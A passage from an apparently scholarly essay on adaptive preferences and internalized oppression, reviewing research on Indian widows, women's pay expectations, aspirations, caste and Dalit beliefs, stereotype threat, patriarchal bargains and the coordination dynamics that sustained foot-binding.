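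The widowers may also have been a poor comparison group for the widows, whose poor health Sen inferred from facts about widows in general. Custom made it much easier for Bengali men to remarry than for women, so the men still widowed in 1944 may have been unusually old or sickly. That could explain part of the men's high figure, though hardly why the women's was almost zero. To separate the explanations, a researcher would need to examine the same widows medically and then ask them in private what a healthy woman of their age should be able to do. Without that, the survey gives good reason to distrust self-reports but is rather weak evidence that the widows had adapted.

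### How the lives people see set their goals

*Aspirations and inequality* (Genicot and Ray, 2017) offers a mathematical model of why a person's expectations settle at one level rather than another. In the model, people base their goals partly on their own income and partly on the incomes they see around them. Parents divide their income between spending and investing in a child. They get some satisfaction from whatever income the child ends up with, and extra satisfaction if it exceeds their goal.

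Here is a small version with invented parameters. A mother has an income of 100, and each unit she invests in her daughter gives the daughter 4 units of income later. Her goal for her daughter is the average of her own income and the average income she sees, a rule that Genicot and Ray use in one of their examples. She chooses her investment to maximise

√(what she spends) + ½√(daughter's income) + ¼√(daughter's income above the goal),

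where the last term is zero if the daughter falls short.

| Average income the mother sees | Her goal | What she invests | Daughter's income |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 140 | 120 | 73 | 293 |
| 340 | 220 | 79 | 314 |
| 500 | 300 | 85 | 342 |
| 600 | 350 | 50 | 200 |

As the goal rises from 120 to 300, the mother invests more to keep her daughter above it. At 350 she gives up. Her best way of still reaching the goal would be to invest about 92 and live on 8, which would give her a score of 2.9 + 9.6 + 1.0 = 13.5. If she ignores the goal, she spends 50 and invests 50, and her score is 7.1 + 7.1, or about 14.1. The sudden fall in the last row is the model's central result. A goal moderately above someone's present position encourages effort, but one too far above it has no effect or discourages effort.

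The example also illustrates Sen's worry about satisfaction. The mother who sees an average income of 140 scores 17.0, and the mother who sees 500 scores 14.7, although the second mother's daughter ends up richer. In Genicot and Ray's model, raising a person's goal never makes her more satisfied with her present position. A survey would find the most contentment among the mothers who had seen the lowest incomes.

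Genicot and Ray allow for a person to set her goals by looking only at people she regards as similar to herself, who make up her "aspirations window." They mention occupation, caste, religion and geography as possible boundaries, and sex seems an obvious addition. A girl who knows no women with jobs may see plenty of prosperous men in her town and still not aspire to what they have, because she doesn't regard them as similar to herself. Her goals would then stay low even as the town got richer.

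In the model, people underinvest either because their goals are low or because they have given up on high ones. Genicot and Ray contrast those who have given up with the poor people described by the anthropologist Arjun Appadurai, who lack the capacity to aspire. The two groups are hard to tell apart in a survey, because someone who has failed to reach a goal may not mention it when asked about her ambitions. Yet they need opposite treatment. Showing people more impressive lives could help those with low goals but do nothing for those who have given up, or even make things worse. Genicot and Ray cite research in the United States and France which found that students from poor families were less likely to drop out if their aspirations came down to a level they could reach.

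### What women think they should be paid

Experiments on pay provide more direct evidence that people's expectations depend on whom they compare themselves with. In *Overworked and Underpaid*, Major, McFarlin and Gagnon (1984) gave American students a task and then asked them to pay themselves in private whatever they thought was fair. Women took less than men for the same work. When the experimenters told students what other participants had taken, the difference disappeared. In a second experiment, the pay was fixed and the students decided how much work to do for it. Women worked longer than men, did more and made fewer mistakes.

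Jost (1997), in *An Experimental Replication of the Depressed-Entitlement Effect among Women*, found a similar result at Yale, where one might expect women to be unusually confident. Students wrote down their thoughts on a topic and decided what the work was worth. The women paid themselves about 18 per cent less than the men did, although independent judges who didn't know who had written what saw no difference in quality.

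The usual explanation is that women compare their pay with other women's and with their own past pay. Since women generally earn less, a woman can ask for less than a man and sincerely believe it is the going rate. The 1984 experiment supports this, because the gap disappeared when the women learned the average pay. If they had taken less because they thought their work was below average, they should still have paid themselves less than the average after learning it.

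These students set their pay privately and had little to fear from anyone, so it is hard to explain the results as modesty feigned out of fear. They might still have taken less out of politeness to the experimenter, whose money it was. The sums were also small, and someone who takes too little for half an hour's work in a laboratory might still bargain hard over a salary. But the experiments do show that a woman can have an ordinary desire for money, and no particular belief that women are inferior, and still think she is due less. They also suggest that better information can change her view within minutes, though expectations about marriage or schooling that have built up since childhood are unlikely to change so quickly.

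### Television arrives in the village

In *The Power of TV*, Jensen and Oster (2009) studied what happened when cable television arrived in rural India and women could see other ways of living. Cable carried many serials about urban families, in which women were often educated, worked outside the home and had few children. They used a yearly survey of households in 180 villages from 2001 to 2003. Cable arrived in 21 of the villages during that time, and they compared changes in women's answers there with changes in villages that already had cable or didn't get it.

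After cable arrived, women named fewer situations in which it was acceptable for a husband to beat his wife, and fewer said they wanted their next child to be a boy. They also reported more say in household decisions and more freedom to go out. On some measures, the changes were as large as the difference associated with about five more years of schooling, and within two years they closed between 45 and 70 per cent of the gap in attitudes between rural and urban areas. Fertility also fell, and there was weaker evidence that more young children went to school.

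Villages that get cable early may be changing in other ways, since a road or a new factory could bring both cable and new ideas. Jensen and Oster found no sign that attitudes in these villages had already been moving differently before cable arrived. Television may also have taught women which answers an educated interviewer would like to hear. The fall in births is evidence against this, because a woman can't have fewer children just to please an interviewer. Her behaviour could still have changed because her husband had been watching too.

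The study doesn't settle whether women's own goals had changed. A woman may come to think that beating is wrong, and want fewer children, without picturing herself with a job in the city. Genicot and Ray cite the study as evidence that television can affect aspirations by exposing people to different lifestyles, but in their model the lives of rich urban women could also be too remote from viewers' own to encourage them. Nussbaum quotes Lila Datania, a vegetable vendor in Ahmedabad who made videos with a self-employed women's organisation, on the advantage of examples closer to the women's own lives. Datania said that when poor women saw other poor women working as health workers, they thought they could learn to do it too.

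### A woman runs the council

India's reservation of village council seats for women provides a test with models of roughly that kind. A 1993 constitutional amendment required a third of councils to have a woman as leader, and officials in West Bengal chose those councils at random, so differences between villages with and without a reserved post should be due to the reservation. Beaman, Duflo and colleagues (2012), in *Female Leadership Raises Aspirations and Educational Attainment for Girls*, used 8,453 surveys of parents and of adolescents aged 11 to 15 in 495 villages. They asked parents what education, marriage age and occupation they wanted for their children, and asked the adolescents what they wanted for themselves.

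In villages where the leader's post had never been reserved for a woman, people had lower ambitions for girls than for boys. In villages assigned a woman leader for two election cycles, this gap was 20 per cent smaller among parents and 32 per cent smaller among adolescents. The gap in educational attainment between boys and girls disappeared, and girls spent less time on household chores.

The economists concluded that the leaders mostly acted as role models, because they found no change in young women's opportunities for work. This is plausible, since better jobs, had there been any, could have raised the girls' ambitions instead. But Chattopadhyay and Duflo (2004) had found in *Women as Policy Makers* that women leaders also spent more on things village women asked for, especially drinking water. A girl who no longer has to fetch water has more time for school, whatever she thinks of the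 council leader. Such practical changes might explain some of the improvement in schooling, but they explain the change in girls' career ambitions less easily.

About two-thirds of the gap in adolescents' ambitions remained after two terms, as did four-fifths of the gap among parents. *Powerful Women* (2009), an earlier study of the same policy by Beaman, Chattopadhyay and colleagues, found that villagers who had had a woman leader rated women as more effective leaders than other villagers did, and were more likely to elect women afterwards. Their stated preference for male leaders did not weaken, so their views of women's ability seem to have changed faster than their views about who should lead.

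### Talking about it in class

Researchers tried to change opinions directly in Haryana, one of the two states with the lowest ratios of women to men in Sen's figures. *Reshaping Adolescents' Gender Attitudes* (Dhar, Jain and Jayachandran, 2022) evaluated a programme in which staff from the human rights organisation Breakthrough led classroom discussions about gender roles over two school years. The researchers randomly assigned 314 government schools to the programme or to a comparison group. About 14,000 boys and girls, in their early teens at the start, answered the surveys.

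The programme made attitudes more favourable to equality by 0.18 standard deviations, enough to move a student from the middle of the distribution to about the 57th percentile. That amounts to converting about 16 per cent of the attitudes that had opposed equality. Students also reported behaving more equally. Boys, for example, said they did more housework. The effects were still there two years after the classes ended.

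After two years of such discussions, students would know which answers the programme's staff preferred, so the researchers had also measured each student's general tendency to give socially approved answers. The effect was no larger among students with a strong tendency. At the follow-up, the researchers found only weak evidence that the programme affected two choices with some practical consequence: whether girls applied for a scholarship and whether students signed a petition against dowry. So the change in opinion was probably sincere, but it isn't clear how much students would act on it when doing so had practical consequences.

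The programme did not raise girls' own educational and career aspirations. In West Bengal, adolescents' ambitions changed without lessons on equality, after women had led the council for two terms. The two studies differ in place, period and measures, so the contrast is only suggestive, but it fits the idea that a girl's goals depend on what she sees women like her doing. Lessons can persuade her that women should be free to work and still leave her with no particular job in mind for herself.

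## Whether low castes come to believe they are inferior

A girl who has no particular job in mind may still think that women are as able as men. Much of the research on whether people believe their own group is inferior concerns caste.

A caste is a hereditary group whose members nearly always marry one another and which neighbouring groups rank above or below themselves. India has roughly 3,000 to 4,000 castes, and a typical village has about a dozen. Hindu texts describe four ranked classes: Brahmins (priests and teachers), Kshatriyas (warriors and rulers), Vaishyas (traders and farmers) and Shudras (artisans and labourers). The Untouchables ranked below all four, and the high castes considered their touch polluting. They were taught as religious doctrine that they had earned their low birth through misdeeds in earlier lives and had a duty to do their caste's work, such as removing waste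 or tanning leather. *Caste in Stone* (Hoff and Pandey, 2026) describes how custom also barred them from temples, shared wells and most schools. India's constitution outlawed untouchability, but people in many villages still practise it. Members of these castes now often call themselves Dalits, meaning "the oppressed", and the government calls them Scheduled Castes.

### Graded inequality

B. R. Ambedkar, who was born into an Untouchable caste and chaired the committee that drafted India's constitution, explained the stability of caste without assuming that anyone feels inferior. In *The Hindu and His Belief in Caste*, published after his death in 1956, he contrasted ordinary inequality with what he called graded inequality. In a society with only a high group and a low group, everyone in the low group has the same grievance, and they can combine to overthrow the system. In graded inequality,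 every group except the lowest has another group beneath it. The Kshatriyas would like to bring down the Brahmins but won't ally with the Vaishyas, who might then become their equals. The Vaishyas have the same worry about the Shudras, and the Shudras about the Untouchables.

This conclusion depends on how much people value having groups below them. If caste disappeared, the Shudras would lose three sets of superiors and only one set of inferiors. They have a reason to defend the system only if they value having one class below them more than they mind having three above. Ambedkar thought they did, because having Untouchables below them let even poor and unimportant Hindus feel that they were somebody.

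There is some evidence that poor men will turn down work to protect their rank. Hoff and Pandey describe a field experiment by Oh (2023) among casual labourers in rural India. The men were less willing to accept a job if it involved even ten minutes of a task associated with another caste, particularly a caste ranked below their own.

Ambedkar's argument explains least about the Untouchables, because the four-class system placed nobody below them. But the Untouchables are divided into many castes, which also rank one another. Anthropologists have argued for decades about whether this ranking means Untouchables accept the values that put them at the bottom.

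### What anthropologists saw and heard

The French anthropologist Louis Dumont thought that low castes do come to believe they are inferior. *Caste, Anthropology of*, an encyclopedia article, describes his principle of hierarchy as "a universal consensus of values" at every level of society. Earlier writers had little evidence for such a consensus. *Is There Still Untouchability in India?* (Deliège, 2002) points out that the first theorists of caste had no first-hand knowledge of Untouchables and tended to rely on sacred texts, which could hardly show what Untouchables thought.

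Michael Moffatt did fieldwork among Untouchables in Endavur, a village in Tamil Nadu, in southern India. In *An Untouchable Community in South India* (1979), he reported that they had recreated among themselves nearly every institution that the higher castes excluded them from. The village's priests and washermen would not serve them, so they had their own, who formed separate castes with their own ranks. The largest Untouchable caste looked down on the leather-workers much as the higher castes looked down on it. Moffatt called this replication and took it as evidence that Untouchables shared the wider culture's beliefs about rank.

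In *Replication and consensus*, Deliège (1992) replied that the two are not necessarily linked. Some of what Moffatt saw has a practical explanation, because people whom the washerman turns away still need someone to wash their clothes. This doesn't explain why they think less of the family that does the washing. Ambedkar's argument might, since a caste near the bottom gains some standing from having another caste below it, whether or not its members believe in pollution.

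Other anthropologists heard a good deal of dissent. Gerald Berreman worked in a Himalayan village in the late 1950s with a Brahmin interpreter. When the interpreter fell ill and Berreman replaced him with a Muslim, low-caste villagers began to speak much more freely. Joan Mencher, who also worked in Tamil Nadu, argued in 1974 that caste looks very different to labourers at the bottom, who experience it mainly as exploitation. Mark Juergensmeyer studied the Punjab, where Untouchables had founded a religious movement called Ad Dharm in the 1920s. It taught that they were the original people of India and that invaders had conquered them, which contradicted the idea that they had earned their position in a past life.

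Dalit castes also have origin stories that contradict the Brahmins' account. According to Hoff and Pandey, who draw on Deliège's work, the stories usually say that a caste once had high status and lost it through a trick or a terrible accident. In one that Paraiyars tell in Tamil Nadu, a god asks two brothers to remove a dead cow. The elder says his younger brother will do it, but in Tamil the words sound like "my younger brother is a Brahmin". The younger brother's descendants become Brahmins, and the elder's become Untouchables.

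Either side could cite this story. The Paraiyars who tell it don't think they are impure by nature, and a misheard sentence is no reason to think they deserve their rank. Yet the story presupposes that Brahmins rank above people who handle carcasses, and the only complaint in it is about who ended up in which position.

Much of the disagreement comes from treating two beliefs as one. Someone can believe that castes should be ranked by purity without believing that her own caste belongs where others put it. Moffatt's observations are mostly evidence that Dalits hold the first belief, and the origin stories are evidence that they reject the second. A Dalit who thinks the caste system is sound but ranks her own people wrongly has not internalized her oppression in the full sense, because she rejects the claim that she is inferior, though she may still treat the caste below hers as inferior.

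*Replication Reconsidered*, a conference paper on prejudice between Dalit castes, rejects the two usual explanations for it, that Dalits consent to the caste order and that they are simply inconsistent. The charge of inconsistency does seem hasty. A man who says that nobody should treat him as polluting, but who won't eat with leather-workers, contradicts himself only if he objects to ranking in general.

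### Claiming a higher place

The Indian anthropologist M. N. Srinivas described something similar among castes higher up. In a 1952 book on the Coorgs of south India, he observed that a low caste could sometimes rise within a generation or two by giving up meat and alcohol and adopting Brahmin rituals, a process he called Sanskritization. A caste that does this claims to be purer than its neighbours think, so it rejects its own rank but appears to accept that castes should be ranked by purity.

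The endorsement may be only apparent. A family that has come to find meat disgusting and a family that only wants its neighbours' respect will both stop buying meat, and an anthropologist would have to know what they eat in private to tell them apart. Srinivas also found that the strategy often failed. South Indian smiths called themselves Brahmins and wore the sacred thread, but other castes did not accept the claim. He thought the strategy could not lift Untouchables out of untouchability at all.

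Some Dalits have rejected the ranking itself. Ambedkar converted to Buddhism in 1956, and several hundred thousand of his followers did the same within days. Converting publicly required sacrifice, and it is difficult to explain why so many did it if Dalits generally thought Hindu teaching was right about them. The conversions don't show what the many Dalits who stayed Hindu believed.

### How much discrimination Dalits report

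Recent surveys seem at first to support the idea of consensus. When the Pew Research Center interviewed almost 30,000 Indian adults in 2019 and 2020, only about a quarter of Scheduled Caste respondents said there was a lot of discrimination against Scheduled Castes, compared with about a fifth of Indians overall.

Yet untouchability is widespread. Hoff and Pandey cite a 2011–12 national survey in which 43 per cent of Brahmins said that someone in their household practised it. They also cite a study of 1,589 villages in Gujarat, which found that non-Dalits in more than 97 per cent of the villages forbade Dalits to touch their water pots or utensils.

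Dalits who report little discrimination may be comparing the present with a worse past. The political scientist Devesh Kapur and colleagues surveyed Dalit households in two parts of Uttar Pradesh and asked how village customs in 1990 compared with those in 2007. Most households remembered that only Dalits had removed other people's dead animals in 1990, but few said this was still true in 2007. A person who has seen that change might reasonably say that there isn't much discrimination now. The change also suggests that few Dalits had considered the work their proper duty, since they seem to have dropped it when they could. Others may not notice exclusion because they grew up knowing which houses to avoid, so nobody has to turn them away. People in either position could report little discrimination without thinking that Dalits deserve any.

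### Boys solving mazes

Interviews can only record what people are willing to say about themselves. In *Making Up People* (2012), the economists Karla Hoff and Priyanka Pandey instead tested whether a reminder of caste changes how well people perform. Their experiments in Uttar Pradesh involved 288 high-caste and 294 Dalit boys in the sixth and seventh grades. The boys, who came mostly from different villages, sat in groups of six and had two fifteen-minute rounds to solve printed mazes. In the basic version, they earned one rupee for each maze they solved.

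In some groups, made up of three high-caste and three Dalit boys, nobody mentioned caste. In others, the experimenter began by reading out each boy's name, village, father's name, grandfather's name and caste, and the boy nodded to confirm them. Some of these groups were also mixed, and others were entirely high-caste or entirely Dalit.

When nobody mentioned caste, the Dalit boys did about as well as the high-caste boys. Among boys paid by the maze, Dalits in mixed groups solved an average of 8.6 mazes over the two rounds without the announcement of caste and 6.9 with it, a drop of 20 per cent. The scores of high-caste boys in mixed groups barely changed. Across all versions of the experiment, the estimated chance of failing to solve a single maze rose with the announcement from 1 to 11 per cent for a Dalit boy and fell from 8 to 2 per cent for a high-caste boy.

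Some boys played the second round as a contest that paid the winner six rupees a maze and the others nothing. The contest raised Dalit boys' output by 28 per cent when nobody had mentioned caste, but lowered it by 38 per cent in all-Dalit groups that had heard the announcement.

High-caste boys also did worse in segregated groups, solving about 26 per cent fewer mazes. Hoff and Pandey suggest that segregation reminded these boys of a world in which their status was guaranteed, so they felt less need to try. If so, a reminder of caste can lower a boy's performance without making him feel inferior.

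#### If the boys doubted themselves

One possibility is that Dalit boys have absorbed the belief that they are less able, and that the announcement brought it to mind. Hoff and Pandey describe a model by Hoff and the economist Joseph Stiglitz in which such a belief leads to failures that seem to confirm it. In the model, people are more likely to succeed at a task when they are confident, and their confidence depends on how often they think they have succeeded. Someone who believes that his group is inferior dismisses some of his successes as luck, which leaves him less confident and more likely to fail.

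Suppose, with invented numbers, that a boy's chance of success is 20 per cent plus 0.6 times his confidence, where confidence is the share of successes among the attempts he counts. A boy who counts every attempt settles at a success rate of 50 per cent, since 20 + 0.6 × 50 = 50. A second boy starts at the same rate but doesn't count half of his successes.

| Successes in 100 attempts | Dismissed as luck | Share of successes among the rest | Next success rate |
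| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 50 | 25 | 25 of 75, or 33% | 40% |
| 40 | 20 | 20 of 80, or 25% | 35% |
| 35 | 17.5 | 17.5 of 82.5, or 21% | 33% |

His success rate eventually settles at about 31 per cent, and this poor record seems to confirm what he believed about his group. He thinks he succeeds only 18 per cent of the time, so he underrates even his reduced performance. Researchers can look for this underestimate, because a boy who does badly for some other reason should judge his results about right.

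#### If the boys expected unfair treatment

Low-caste boys may instead have expected a high-caste adult to cheat them. In *Belief systems and durable inequalities*, Hoff and Pandey (2004) found that the gap between the castes disappeared when a random draw influenced the rewards. They then ran a second experiment to test whether the boys doubted themselves or distrusted the person judging them.

In this second experiment, reported in *Opportunity is not everything* (Hoff and Pandey, 2005), boys learned to solve a logic puzzle and then chose between a sure payment and a larger one that they would receive only if they solved another puzzle. A boy who doubts his own ability should avoid the gamble under any payment rule, while one who expects prejudice should avoid it mainly when someone has discretion over whether he has succeeded. When success triggered the payment automatically, announcing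 caste made no significant difference. When a judge had discretion, 67 per cent of Dalit boys in segregated groups refused the gamble, compared with 30 per cent of high-caste boys.

This fits mistrust better than self-doubt, but Hoff and Pandey have interpreted it inconsistently. In 2004 they wrote that their experiments ruled out a lack of self-confidence as the explanation. In 2012 they treated the same gamble as a test of self-confidence and concluded that segregation had lowered the Dalit boys' confidence. In 2026 they called the result direct evidence of mistrust, but also wrote that anxiety about how others see them lowers low-caste people's self-confidence.

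Mistrust doesn't fully explain the maze results, though. Dalit boys who had heard the announcement mostly tried to solve their mazes and failed, rather than leaving them blank as they might have if they thought the work was pointless. This suggests that something was interfering with their concentration. Self-doubt or worry about unfair treatment could have done that.

The low-caste boys may also have been afraid of doing well. A high-caste woman ran every session, and they may have known that success could be dangerous. Hoff and Pandey cite Smriti Sharma's finding that violent crime against Dalits and members of India's officially listed tribes rises when their living standards catch up with those of the high castes.

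Evidence from schools also suggests that low-caste families expect bad treatment and resent it. Hoff and Pandey describe a study of rural Pakistan by Jacoby and Mansuri, who found that low-caste children were less likely to enrol if the nearest school was in a settlement where a high caste owned most of the land. This effect accounted for the whole enrolment gap between high and low castes. Low-caste women told the researchers that teachers let high-caste girls sit indoors under the fans while the women's own children sat outside in the sun and dust. Someone who saw only the enrolment figures could easily have attributed the gap to low ambition.

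The 20 per cent drop in the maze results is also less certain than it appears. After Hoff and Pandey allowed for school grade, previous experience of mazes and how many others in the group a boy knew, the drop among Dalit boys in mixed groups was no longer statistically significant, though the gap between them and the high-caste boys still was. They calculated their margins of error as if each boy's results were independent, although all six boys in a group went through the same session. Only five all-Dalit groups were paid per maze in both rounds, so one badly run session could have changed the average considerably.

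### Dolls and self-esteem in the United States

American psychologists had been looking since the 1930s for signs that people absorb a belief in their own inferiority. In the best-known study, published in 1947, Kenneth and Mamie Clark showed brown and white dolls to 253 Black children aged three to seven. They asked each child which doll they would like to play with, which looked bad, and which looked like them. Two-thirds chose a white doll to play with, and 59 per cent said a brown one looked bad. Two children ran out of the room in tears when asked which doll looked like them. The Supreme Court cited Kenneth Clark's work when it ruled against school segregation in 1954.

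The results are poor evidence that segregated schools caused the problem. At mixed schools in Massachusetts, 72 per cent of Black children chose a white doll to play with, compared with 62 per cent at segregated schools in Arkansas. The Clarks had no white children for comparison, and brown dolls were uncommon at the time, so some children may have picked the more familiar toy. In 1976 the psychologist W. Curtis Banks reviewed later studies of this kind and found that in most of them Black children's choices did not differ reliably from chance. William Cross, another psychologist, objected that a child's opinion of a doll may reveal little about her opinion of herself.

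Studies that measured self-esteem directly did not find the damage that many people had inferred from the doll experiments. Jean Twenge and Jennifer Crocker combined hundreds of comparisons in 2002 and found that Black Americans scored about 0.19 standard deviations higher than white Americans, so the average Black respondent scored higher than roughly 57 per cent of white respondents. If low social status generally made people think badly of themselves, Black Americans should have scored lower.

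Crocker and Brenda Major had suggested in 1989 that people might protect their self-esteem by blaming a rejection on prejudice, comparing themselves mainly with members of their own group, or caring less about things their group does badly at. The last two resemble processes from earlier sections. A woman who compares her wages only with other women's may ask for too little, and a boy who decides that school doesn't matter has adapted much as Elster's fox did. High self-esteem can therefore exist alongside low expectations, and may sometimes depend on them.

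High self-esteem can also exist alongside a low opinion of one's group. Questionnaires usually ask whether a person feels that she has worth, and someone who thinks poorly of her people may consider herself an exception. Average scores also don't simply follow social position. Asian Americans scored about 0.30 standard deviations below white Americans despite having higher average incomes, probably in part because cultures differ in how acceptable it is to praise oneself. The comparison of self-esteem between groups is strong evidence against a general claim that oppressed people feel worthless, but weaker evidence against the claim that some of them believe particular stereotypes.

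### Stereotype threat

Hoff and Pandey were looking for an effect that psychologists call stereotype threat, in which people do worse on a test when they are reminded of a stereotype that their group is bad at it. Claude Steele and Joshua Aronson introduced the idea in 1995 with experiments on Stanford students. Black students did worse on a difficult verbal test, relative to their earlier test scores, when the experimenters said it measured ability. In one experiment, asking them to state their race before the test had a similar effect.

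Large studies have mostly failed to support the idea. Replication Index's *Hidden Figures Replication Failures in the Stereotype Threat Literature* (2017), a blog post, points to field experiments in which Lawrence Stricker and William Ward asked some people for their ethnicity and sex before a real exam and others after it. Stricker and Ward found no effect big enough to matter in practice. Two other psychologists reanalysed the data and argued that asking beforehand did lower women's calculus scores, which Stricker and Ward disputed. Flore, Mulder and Wicherts tested more than 2,000 Dutch secondary-school students in a study published in 2018 and found no overall effect on girls' mathematics scores. *A Secondary Replication Attempt of Stereotype Susceptibility* found that reminding Asian women of their ethnicity or sex did not change their mathematics scores.

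There may still be a small effect in some settings. Shewach, Sackett and Quint (2019) combined the experiments that most resembled real exams and found an average drop of about 0.14 standard deviations, which shrank further when they allowed for unpublished null results. The announcement in the maze experiment was much more explicit than a box on a form, and caste may matter more to a village boy than a stereotype about mathematics does to a Dutch teenager. But these replications are still a reason to expect that the true effect on Dalit boys is smaller than Hoff and Pandey measured.

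Even a large effect would be weak evidence of internalized oppression. Steele and Aronson argued that stereotype threat can harm a student who doesn't believe the stereotype, because it is enough to worry that others believe it or that a bad result will seem to confirm it. A Dalit boy who is sure he is as clever as anyone in the room could still lose concentration when a high-caste stranger reads out his caste.

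Hoff and Pandey report that Buraku students, whose ancestors did ritually unclean work such as tanning and slaughtering, do worse at school in Japan than other Japanese students. In the United States, where people see them simply as East Asians, they do better than American students. If they had a settled belief in their own inferiority, it would presumably have persisted after they emigrated. But families who emigrate may be unusually ambitious, and emigration also took them away from the people who discriminated against them, so we can't tell from the improvement how much of the earlier gap came from what the students thought of themselves.

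## Accepting harmful customs because refusing alone costs more

Bargained compliance can keep a custom going even when the people who follow it know that it harms them and want it to end. A mother in nineteenth-century China might have thought her daughter as good as any son and hated the idea of crippling her, but bound the girl's feet anyway because no respectable family would otherwise take her as a bride, and the other futures open to her seemed worse.

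In *Bargaining with Patriarchy* (1988), the sociologist Deniz Kandiyoti called the rules under which women make such choices a patriarchal bargain. Women submit to restrictions in return for protection, economic support and eventually some power over other people. She used the word "bargain" with some reluctance, because it suggests a deal between equals and women usually bargain from the weaker position.

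Her main example is a kind of household once common in North Africa, the Muslim Middle East, India and China. A girl marries young and moves in with her husband's parents. She has no usable claim to her father's land, ranks below all the men and the older women, and secures her place only by having sons. Years later, her sons' wives move in and she has authority over them. Her sons will also support her in old age.

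A woman's stake in this system therefore grows as she gets older. A bride of eighteen would gain a lot from a reform that let young couples live apart from their parents. A woman of forty-five has already served her mother-in-law, and the same reform would take away the authority she has been waiting for. Kandiyoti cites the anthropologist Margery Wolf's figures on suicide among Chinese women. Before the 1930s, rates were highest among young women, especially new brides. They then rose sharply among women over 45, as sons gained more freedom to choose their wives.

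In much of sub-Saharan Africa, wives with land or trade of their own openly refused worse terms. When a rice project in Gambia gave irrigated land and credit only to men, women would not work on their husbands' plots for nothing, and the men had to pay them or lend them land. These women had also grown up with different ideas about marriage, so the contrast between regions doesn't prove that options made the difference. The Gambian project offers stronger evidence, because women were hardest to recruit in the rainy season, when they could grow their own rice in the swamps. Their upbringing was the same all year, which suggests that the seasonal difference came from their options.

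The bargain can also explain why some women defend the old rules most strongly when the rules are failing them. As poverty made men less able to support their families, some women who had to go out to work began to veil more carefully, to show that they still deserved protection. An observer could easily take this strategy for devotion. But Kandiyoti thought that women also internalize the system, and wrote that the prospect of inheriting a senior woman's authority encourages them to do so thoroughly. A woman who expects to give orders to her daughters-in-law one day has a reason to believe that daughters-in-law should obey.

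### Agarwal's objection to Sen

Sen argued that deprived people often come to accept an unequal order as legitimate and so become accomplices in it. The economist Bina Agarwal (1997), in *"Bargaining" and Gender Relations*, replied that "compliance need not imply complicity." A woman who lowers her eyes when her husband comes home may agree that he should rule, or she may comply because she has no money and nowhere to go.

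Agarwal's evidence is what rural women in South Asia did without their husbands' knowledge. Women in Bangladesh stored rice in a neighbour's house or had a neighbour raise a goat for them. In Pakistan's North-West Frontier Province, wives secretly sold household grain. Their husbands called this theft, but the wives considered it fair payment for their work. Sri Lankan women who processed coconut fibre hid their earnings in several places, so that after a beating they could reveal one and let the husband think he had everything.

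Agarwal also reinterpreted behaviour that looks like self-sacrifice. Many women in northern India give their sons better food than their daughters. Agarwal doubted that this was pure altruism, since it favours one sex. A mother who will depend on her son in widowhood has a selfish reason to keep him healthy. Women in Bangladesh used to give up their inheritance to their brothers, but more of their daughters now claim theirs. Agarwal points out that brothers once offered support in return, and that this support was becoming less reliable, so both generations may have been looking after themselves.

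These examples are good evidence that many women wanted more than they openly asked for, but weaker evidence that they rejected men's authority. A wife can secretly take rice from the family store and still believe that a husband should be head of the household. Agarwal accepts that women sometimes believe ideas that benefit men, such as the idea that childcare is women's work. Her evidence also has little bearing on cases like that of the Calcutta widow, who may have misjudged her own health.

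The disagreement matters for anyone trying to help. Sen's account implied that women needed to be persuaded that they deserved better. Agarwal thought they needed less of this persuasion than he implied. They needed reason to believe that they could do better, and the land, income or allies to make that possible.

### Mixed reasons for veiling

The Pirzada women, whose seclusion an earlier section described, do not fit neatly into either group. Uma Narayan's *Minds of Their Own* (2002) uses them to criticise two stereotypes. The "prisoner of patriarchy" veils only because someone forces her, and the "dupe of patriarchy" endorses everything about the practice.

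The women complained freely that the burqa made them faint in hot weather, that they couldn't see properly and tripped into drains, and that it made them look like water buffaloes. They called themselves frogs in a well because seclusion kept them ignorant of what went on nearby. But many felt that the burqa was part of who they were and would have been uncomfortable outside without it. Others liked being able to go out without changing their old clothes, or slip off to the cinema and pass their husbands in the street unrecognised.

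Narayan describes such a choice as accepting a bundle of elements that the woman can't separate. A woman who values modesty and her family's approval, but dislikes the heat and resents having missed school, may reasonably accept the whole bundle. An observer can't infer from her acceptance that she likes any particular part of it, including the seclusion.

We would learn less from lifting the constraint here than in the case of the woman barred from clerking. If the women could go to school and keep their standing without veiling, some would presumably stop. Those who continued might be attached to modesty itself, or they might have built their identity around a rule they never had the power to refuse, and they might not know which was true of them.

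### Foot-binding as a marriage convention

A harmful custom is especially hard to escape when each family's best choice depends on what other families do. In *Ending Footbinding and Infibulation* (1996), the political scientist Gerry Mackie argued that this was true of foot-binding in China and is true of female genital cutting in parts of Africa. Foot-binding usually began when a girl was six to eight. Her mother bent the four smaller toes under the foot and kept it tightly wrapped day and night until it set in a bowed shape about four inches long. Genital cutting ranges from a prick to infibulation, in which the cutter removes much of the external genitals and closes the wound except for a small opening.

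Mackie compared both customs to driving on one side of the road. Even if every driver in a country would prefer the other side, nobody can safely switch alone. He thought the customs began as ways for very powerful men to control many wives or slaves, and that lower-ranking families then copied them to make their daughters acceptable to higher-ranking families. Once men expected a respectable bride to have bound feet, ordinary families had to comply, whatever they thought of the custom.

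*Female genital cutting is not a social coordination norm* (Efferson, Vogt and colleagues, 2015) sets out a simple version of this argument before testing it. Some families follow the custom and want brides who have undergone it, while others reject it and want brides who have not. Two families arrange a marriage only if they agree about the custom. The table uses invented numbers, with a marriage adding 10 to each family's payoff and binding a daughter's feet subtracting 4.

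| What a family does | If the other family binds | If the other family doesn't |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Binds | 10 − 4 = 6 | −4 |
| Doesn't bind | 0 | 10 |

Every family would be better off if nobody bound their daughters' feet, because each would get a payoff of 10 instead of 6. But a family that stops alone falls from 6 to 0, so nobody stops.

Suppose there are 100 families and each meets another at random. If 90 bind, a binding family expects 0.9 × 10 − 4 = 5, and a family that has stopped expects only 1. If 70 bind, both expect 3. Once more than 30 families have stopped, the remaining families do better by stopping too, and the custom collapses.

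A public pledge can take families past that point in one step. If 40 families stop together, each can expect 4, against 2 for those who still bind. The families that stop would still be worse off at first than when everyone got 6. The Chinese reform societies dealt with this by having members promise not to bind their daughters' feet and not to let their sons marry women with bound feet. Members' daughters could then find husbands inside the society, and a big enough society could offer its members nearly the full 10 straight away. Teaching people about the harm also helps, because if families come to rate the harm of binding at 6, only 20 have to stop before the rest follow.

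The history of foot-binding fits this account fairly well. Imperial edicts against the practice failed in 1665 and 1847. Missionaries founded the first pledge society in 1874, and large national ones followed in the 1890s. In Tinghsien, a conservative rural area south of Beijing, 99 per cent of women had bound feet in the 1889 figures, 94 per cent in 1899 and none in 1919.

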